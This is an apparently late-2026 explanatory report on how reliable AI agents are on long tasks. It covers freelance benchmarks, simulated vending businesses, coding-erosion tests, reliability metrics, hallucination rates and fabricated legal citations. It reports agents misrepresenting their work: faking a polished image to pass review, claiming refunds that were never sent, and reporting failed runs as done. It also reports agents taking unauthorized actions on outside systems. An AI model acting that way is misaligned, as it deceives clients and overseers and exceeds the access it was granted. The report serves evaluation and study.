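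Human judges are still needed because an AI judge could not reliably replace them. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a crude 3D model. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and agents are bad at that kind of work.

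The projects are still more self-contained than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires teamwork or contact with the client, and every brief contains the information needed to finish. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tasks wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. But agents also can't send the client a draft for feedback, which could have prevented some of the failures.

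### Running a shop

*AutoVend* (2026) distinguishes tests of running a business from tests that end with a single transaction. A freelance project ends when the client accepts it, whereas the stock a shop orders in March determines what it has to sell in April.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tests agents in a simple business simulation. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for a vending machine's site, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the money. These tasks are easy individually, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can keep doing them over a long period.

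In the original Vending-Bench test, which has models run a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run it sold nothing. In one failed run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, couldn't restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the context window filling up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

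Newer models work for longer before they break down. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year. That is a large improvement, but the company estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 also told customers that it had sent refunds when it hadn't.

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Claude gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told people to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

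In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models had better tools and had to follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but Claude was still ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The tests with a simulated machine had not included customers who enjoy tricking the agent.

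### Software that has to keep changing

A programmer's quick fix can make later work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this in coding agents with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The agent doesn't know what later stages will require, never sees the tests, and starts each stage with only the code it wrote before.

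A stage counts as solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. In the original study, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages, and no agent solved a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code deteriorated. They gave each function a complexity mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

A function's mass is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have a combined mass of 10 × 4 × √16 = 160, so erosion is 50%. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

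Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one of them, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's leaderboard, had newer results in November 2026:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Average of 473 human projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages solved, with all earlier tests | 14.8% | 16.3% | Not tested |
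| Stages that passed the core tests | 66.8% | 69.4% | Not tested |
| Erosion | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Astra solved 32 stages, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code is less wordy than the average human project but more eroded.

The low solve rates need careful interpretation, partly because one early mistake can spoil every later stage. GPT-5.5 solved 28% when only the tests for the current stage counted. Nobody gave the problems to human programmers, who might also have missed many of the hidden cases. The comparison with human projects is also rough, because a stage adds a whole feature while a human programmer's saved change may be a few lines.

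It also isn't clear that messy code caused the failures, although the evidence that agents' code gets worse is much stronger. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bad habits, its average erosion fell by more than half, but it solved 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%. With these instructions, agents generally started with cleaner code, but it still got worse as they worked.

### Desktop work and research

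*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests 108 office jobs that require an agent to use several desktop programs. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the jobs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that agents fail mainly because they struggle to keep track of constraints, remember information found along the way, notice changes that aren't visible on the screen, and check the result.

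OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit. An agent that earned nine-tenths of the credit on every job would score 90% by OpenAI's method and 0% if only fully completed jobs counted. The 72.6% is therefore an upper limit on the share of jobs Astra fully completed. Other later results allowed different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands, while most of the official baselines could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The 20.6% score remains the best guide to full completion under the original conditions, though it is probably out of date.

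Research has less definite goals than office work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results because the agents had made little progress on the questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

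Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. There was also no comparison with human researchers given the same questions and six days. The contrast between good engineering and weak research is still informative because the same agents produced both.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In October, it estimated a 35% success rate for research tasks of that length. If over half of those successes still needed intervention, the agents finished fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

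### How the failures show

An agent can lose an instruction when its harness summarizes a long history. Suppose a manager says at nine o'clock that no customer may get an email before Friday. By noon the summary includes the customer list but not the ban, so the agent sends the emails. The work may look competent to anyone who doesn't remember the ban.

An early error is harder to spot because each later step can be sensible given what came before. Sonnet's trouble with the vending machine began with one wrong belief about a delivery. Similarly, if an agent reads a spreadsheet column as dollars when it is in cents, every chart made from that column will be wrong, but the charts will all agree with each other. Checking the final report for consistency won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the source.

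Agents also report work as finished when it isn't. GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture is an extreme case, but a video that is too short or a file that won't open is the same problem. A confident final message isn't evidence either way, so the client has to open the files in the program that will use them.

Sometimes an agent does more than anyone asked, perhaps by changing a shared setting or contacting a stranger. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents took unauthorized actions on other organizations' computer systems. The finished work may not reveal such actions, so a manager needs a record of everything the agent did, and it's safer to give the agent only the access the job requires.

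### The port of Bun

Agents have completed one very large job that seems to contradict all this. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating all 535,496 lines took 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first attempts were too slow, so Sumner barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool. He then divided the work among four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own copy of the code. Each change went through two fault-finding reviews before the agents saved it. The translation took about two days.

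At that point none of the new code compiled, meaning the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. Claude went through it one section at a time and fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. He reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Fable 5. But Willison (2026) found a Bun version number higher than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was in use.

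This is much stronger evidence than a demonstration, because many people used the result for real work. It shows that agents can contribute to a half-million-line project without accumulated errors ruining it.

The job also had unusual advantages. The old program defined almost everything the new one should do. The compiler found errors automatically, and Bun's large existing test suite was written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so it could check the program regardless of the language used to implement it. Agents could translate many files at once. People had already worked out the overall design, so the agents didn't face the design choices that cause trouble in SlopCodeBench.

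Sumner's knowledge mattered too, because after five years of working on Bun he could tell when the process was going wrong. A manager who had never seen the code might have waited days for the slow first version to finish. The port also doesn't yet show whether the Rust code will be easy to change in a few years.

### Writing a trial assignment

A company that is considering an agent can learn more from one well-designed job than from a dozen short questions. Suppose a charity wants to merge two donor lists and prepare letters for its spring appeal, a job that would take a temporary worker about a day. It should use copies of the files and a dummy email account, so that mistakes do no harm. The charity can then build in some ordinary difficulties:

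| What the charity includes | What a careful worker does |
|---|---|
| An instruction at the start to prepare letters but send nothing | Still follows it at the end of the day |
| One list that records donations in pence, not pounds | Notices before calculating totals |
| A new appeal date, halfway through | Changes it in every letter, including finished ones |
| Fourteen donors with no address anywhere | Reports them as missing and doesn't invent addresses |
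| Access to a folder of staff records that the job doesn't need | Leaves it alone |
| A request a week later to add a Welsh version | Builds on the earlier work without breaking it |

All six things happen in real offices, so none of them is a trick. The job should be long enough that the harness has to condense its history at least once, or the first difficulty won't test much. For the Welsh version, the agent should start a new session with whatever files and notes it left behind.

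Before the trial begins, the charity should write down what it will accept, and it should give a temporary worker the same files and messages as the agent. Someone who didn't set up the trial should open the letters, compare a sample with the original lists and read the log of the agent's actions. That person should also record every minute anyone spends helping. An agent that finishes in 20 minutes but needs three hours of corrections may still save time, but the charity can't leave it unsupervised.

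### What is still brittle

A fair measure is the share of extended jobs that an agent completes to a client's standard without anyone stepping in, compared with a professional in the same field. As of December 2026, the claim that agents are brittle on long work *holds in a weaker form*. It still holds for jobs that depend on judgement. The best published result on the Remote Labor Index, which uses professionals' accepted work as the standard, is 15.8%. The claim is *overtaken* for some very large programming jobs in which an existing program defines the result, software can check it, and an expert supervises.

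Agents' performance falls somewhere in between on work that has a definite right answer but no old version to copy. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with verifiable results. That is three times Fable 5's score on the freelance projects, though the models and tasks differ too much for the ratio to mean much.

The conclusion about freelance work could change quickly, since the best score rose about sixfold in eight months and the July results predate both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The results on research and SlopCodeBench give less reason to expect a sudden change. A convincing counter-example would be a program as large as Bun that agents designed from scratch for a client who kept changing the requirements, and that other programmers could still extend a year later.

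## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent's benchmark score is usually an average success rate. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds also needs to know whether an agent that gets a request right once will get the same request right again. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they handle the same request.

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the share on which all k attempts succeed.

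Take two invented agents that each succeed in half their attempts. Agent A has an even chance on every task. Agent B always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has an even chance on the rest. If attempts are independent, their chances of succeeding four times out of four are:

Agent A: 0.5^4 ≈ 6%

Agent B: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.5^4 ≈ 35%

| | Agent A | Agent B |
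|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 94% | 65% |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | 6% | 35% |

Agent A is better for someone with a good automatic check, because they can run it four times and keep an answer that passes. Without a check, they can't safely leave any task to it. Agent B's user can find out which group each kind of task belongs to by trying it several times. The agent can then do the first third of the tasks alone, people can do the second, and someone can check the agent's work on the last.

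Real agents seem closer to B. GPT-5's attempts at METR's two-hour tasks split into much the same thirds. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a similar pattern in tests by Toloka, a company that sells training data and evaluations. Newer model versions and more reasoning fixed the tasks that models had passed only some of the time, but models still failed 93% to 99% of the tasks they had always failed. In about 74% of the cases where a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed a task, all its failing runs got the same field wrong in the same way. Taking the most common of several answers could therefore just select the shared mistake.

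### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that repeated success is only part of reliability. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

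| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing again? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, data formats, wording of the request |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, how serious the breach is |

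Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, since the agent is then consistently wrong.

The researchers measure robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when requests are reworded scores 0.85.

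Predictability depends on the agent's own confidence, c, which it states after finishing. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Brier score in this study is:

1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong. The other two metrics separately measure two qualities that the Brier score combines. Calibration measures whether an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it is 80% confident about. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the failures.

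The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (measured by the Brier score) and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a database the rest of the time would still have a good average.

### How the Princeton study tested agents

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The study uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

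Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed names and data formats.

Most models handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well, particularly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a misread request in τ-bench can lead to only a few possible actions, whereas in GAIA it can start a completely different web search. Agents repeating a task tended to choose similar types of action but in a different order.

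Recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate than older models' was, but they are much worse at identifying individual failures than at estimating their overall success rate. On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores distinguished correct results from incorrect ones no better than chance.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026) reports figures from the study's first version, which covered models up to late 2025. In that version, reliability improved at half the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh of the rate on the other. Fortune attributes the lower figure to the customer service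 benchmark, τ-bench, but it probably swapped the two, since the researchers found smaller reliability gains on GAIA.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives agents outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. With five runs per task, the chance that two randomly chosen runs of the same task end differently is 0.625 × (1 − consistency). This is about 8% for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent, compared with 50% for an agent whose success on each run is decided by a coin flip.

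The first version of *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported lower consistency scores, from 30% to 75%, but its formula contained a mistake. It gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all end the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no higher than one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. The old scores are still informative because they are, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way.

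### Problems with the comparison

Some of the slow growth in overall reliability is a result of how the researchers built the scale, which complicates comparing it with the growth in accuracy. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent on the dashboard, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. An agent that states 50% confidence on every task also gets a Brier score of 0.75, even though constant confidence gives no information about its performance.

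The Brier score also has a flaw in the opposite direction. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so it counts as more "predictable" just because it fails less often. The researchers designed their metrics not to improve automatically with accuracy, but this one can. Discrimination is a better guide to whether an agent knows when it has failed, and the 15 agents score only 0.54 to 0.75 on it.

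Two benchmarks are enough to show that accuracy and reliability can differ, but not to measure how much they differ for agents in general. In τ-bench, a single task changes the score by nearly four percentage points. Princeton University's *Agent*, the dashboard's page on GPT-5.5, gives the model an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. That difference is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring models.

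The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark, but the choice of harness can greatly affect accuracy. The same team's *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents, reports that Opus 4.5 did far better on a test called CORE-Bench when it ran in Claude Code. The team then declared the test solved. A better harness might also improve consistency, for example by checking each result before the agent moves on.

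On GAIA, too, agents could get the correct answers by opening a file that contained them or finding copies online. A missing software component had also made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfect consistency. The team fixed both problems for the final version.

### When variation is useful

It is sometimes useful for an agent to do a task differently each time. Someone who asks for ten company names wants ten different ones. A programmer with good tests may also prefer varied attempts, because one may work where the others fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out metrics that conflict with an agent's purpose. When an agent handles refunds, the order in which it looks things up matters mostly to an auditor, but two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

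An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded only 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. A manager can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but few would pay for one, so consistency is useful only when read alongside accuracy.

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable. That is true at 100% accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy might one day get high enough for the distinction not to matter. But they think unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for it. They note that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising linearly, but they don't believe it will, because they expect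 the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the one from 90% to 99%.

### Whether newer models do better

In late November 2026, the dashboard's newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.7. All three were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The dashboard has no results for Opus 5 or any version of GPT-6 Astra.

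The only evidence on a slightly later model is *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, from Toloka, a company that sells evaluations. It compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 office workflows and counts a workflow as a success only if the final state of the database is exactly right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5, and its sister model Terra scored seven to nine points lower, although Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. In workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two-thirds of the failures came from an unnecessary extra action or a wrong value written to the database.

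These scores show that an upgrade can break a job that used to work, even when the new model is better on most public tests, so a company should repeat its own trials before switching models. Because the scores measure accuracy, they don't show that GPT-5.6 is less consistent.

### What an error costs and what a check costs

How reliable an agent has to be depends on the job. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person who reviews its work but not to act alone.

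A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. Checking every result pays if:

e × d × L > c

This leaves out the cost of correcting the errors the check finds. Not checking is cheaper when the error rate is below c / (d × L). The calculations below use invented costs and a check that catches nine errors in ten.

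| Job | Cost of a check | Cost of an uncaught error | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customers' emails | €0.50 | €2 | 28% |
| Issuing refunds | €1 | €40 | 2.8% |
| Paying suppliers | €5 | €5,000 | 0.11% |
| Deleting old records from a live database | €20 | €200,000 | 0.011% |

An agent that is right 80% of the time could sort emails unchecked, but somebody should check every refund it issues. If checking a job takes as long as doing it, the agent saves no time. Software tests can check code quickly, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular before they were reliable.

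An agent that can tell when it has probably failed reduces the cost further. For example, if an agent issues 1,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong, the 200 it is least confident about might include 40 of the errors.

| What the shop checks | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| All 1,000 refunds | €1,000 | €200 | €1,200 |
| The 200 least confident | €200 | €560 | €760 |
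| 200 at random | €200 | €1,640 | €1,840 |

If the agent's confidence doesn't predict its errors, as was true for most models on τ-bench, checking the 200 least confident refunds is no better than checking 200 at random, and the shop would do better to check every refund. Toloka also found that models other than GPT reported "done" on 28% to 45% of their failed runs.

Very low error rates are also hard to prove. After n independent trials with no errors, a company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that an agent gets fewer than 0.11% of supplier payments wrong, the company would need about 2,700 trial payments without an error. The Princeton protocol of five runs on 26 airline tasks gives 130 trials, so even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 2.3%.

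### The verdict on reliability

The fairest test of the critics' claim is to give an agent and a trained employee the same routine tasks several times, with some requests reworded, and compare the share of tasks each gets right every time. Nobody has published such results for employees. People usually get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but no one had to answer the same question five times.

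The claim holds for the models on the dashboard. The most accurate agent averaged 80.0% over the two benchmarks, and even the most consistent one gave different results in about one of every twelve pairs of runs. These agents are too unreliable to pay suppliers without someone checking the payments, though they may be fine for sorting emails.

This conclusion is provisional for Astra and Opus 5 as of December 2026, because neither has been tested in these repeated trials. OpenAI's own October estimates of its agents' success at research tasks give no indication that the agents no longer have this problem.

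## Checking for false statements and uneven skill

Repeated runs measure how consistent a model is, but not how often it states something false. Critics say that models hallucinate, giving an invented answer when they could answer "I don't know". They also say that models' skill is uneven, because models fail at tasks most people find easy while succeeding at tasks very few people can do.

### Where invented facts come from

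For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining. A model learns patterns in spelling and grammar that it can apply correctly to sentences that weren't in its training text. Because birthdays follow no pattern, it can learn only the ones in that text, and it learns them best when they are repeated.

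To estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a wood, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species missing from her list is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

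The underlying result connects writing true statements with recognizing them:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two corrections

Judging here means sorting true statements from an equal number of random false ones. A model with no information about someone's birthday can only guess, so it misjudges half the statements. The share of its own statements that are false is at least twice that rate, or 100%, minus two small corrections, so nearly every date it states will be wrong. The first correction is small because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. The second measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small.

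A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would match its training text very poorly. The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and decline the rest.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as any statement that the source documents might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, but it assumes that the training text has no errors. It predicts that hallucination would be worse with real text.

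### What a guess is worth

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has probability p of being right, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer costs k points:

expected score of guessing = p − k(1 − p)

expected score of "I don't know" = 0

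If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than a blank. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
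|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t / (1 − t). That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

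This explains well why a developer who pursues benchmark scores would end up with a model that guesses, but it's less clear how much of the problem it explains. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalize wrong answers however public tests are scored. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company that makes models. But they also reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That suggests later training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct.

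### Hallucination rates in late 2026

A useful test has to treat a wrong answer differently from a refusal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) does this with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Its hallucination rate is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

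In other words, it measures how often a model states a falsehood when it doesn't get the answer right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the best net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The other numbers in this table follow from those by arithmetic and are approximate:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
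|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial answer or refusal | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 17 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 has more knowledge, so it may be the better choice for someone who will check every answer, but Carbon is much safer otherwise.

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the benchmark's earlier version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. Argon's net score isn't among the three best on the new version, which suggests it got no more than about half the questions right.

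The best models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. But that change is unlikely to explain why the rate for Google's models fell from over 80% to 11% or less.

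### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is 69% by Artificial Analysis' definition. The same wrong answers make up 22% of all the questions, and 24% of the answers that were fully right or wrong. A headline could correctly use any of these three figures.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that search documents before answering. Those rates are shares of all queries, so Fable's 22% is a closer comparison than its 69%. The comparison still isn't fair, because the questions were different, the tools could look things up, and Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support. Their study does show that access to documents wasn't enough to prevent hallucination in those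 tools.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide evidence of false statements in real use, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of filings with AI-generated errors. The database includes only cases in which a legal decision confirms the problem, as Willison notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports on an analysis of 3,609 such errors. The cited case didn't exist in 53% of them, the filing misrepresented a real case in 26%, and the filing contained a false quotation in 20%.

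A Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and submitted the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay far more, $109,700, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

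The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported 2,184 in October 2026. Legal Reader counts 574 cases in the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

### Why a growing count doesn't show a growing rate

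The number of filings with invented cases depends on how many people use AI as well as on how often it makes things up. Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Filings written with AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of those with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented case | 20 | 40 |

The count doubles even though the rate halves. Closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers could raise the count further even if the models don't change.

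AI use has grown that fast in some courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four county courts. In Santa Clara, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people there without a lawyer, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA*, which is about a doubling each year. The pace of new American cases also roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026, so wider use could explain most of the increase, although one county is a weak basis for a national estimate.

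Detecting AI text is difficult. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing, and estimated how many new complaints were closer to those than to filings from before ChatGPT. This method can estimate the share of AI-written complaints across the whole court, but it can't prove that AI wrote a particular one.

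*Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, finds that the share filed by people without lawyers has also risen, from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. People without lawyers account for 60% of the American cases with AI errors, according to Legal Reader, so more filings from them would mean more errors even if the models stayed the same.

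The number of new cases may be falling. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports declines worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This doesn't prove that models invent fewer cases either, because lawyers may be checking more and courts may take months to rule on recent filings. Measuring the rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings, but the Stanford study measured only AI use.

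### Clocks, letters and gold medals

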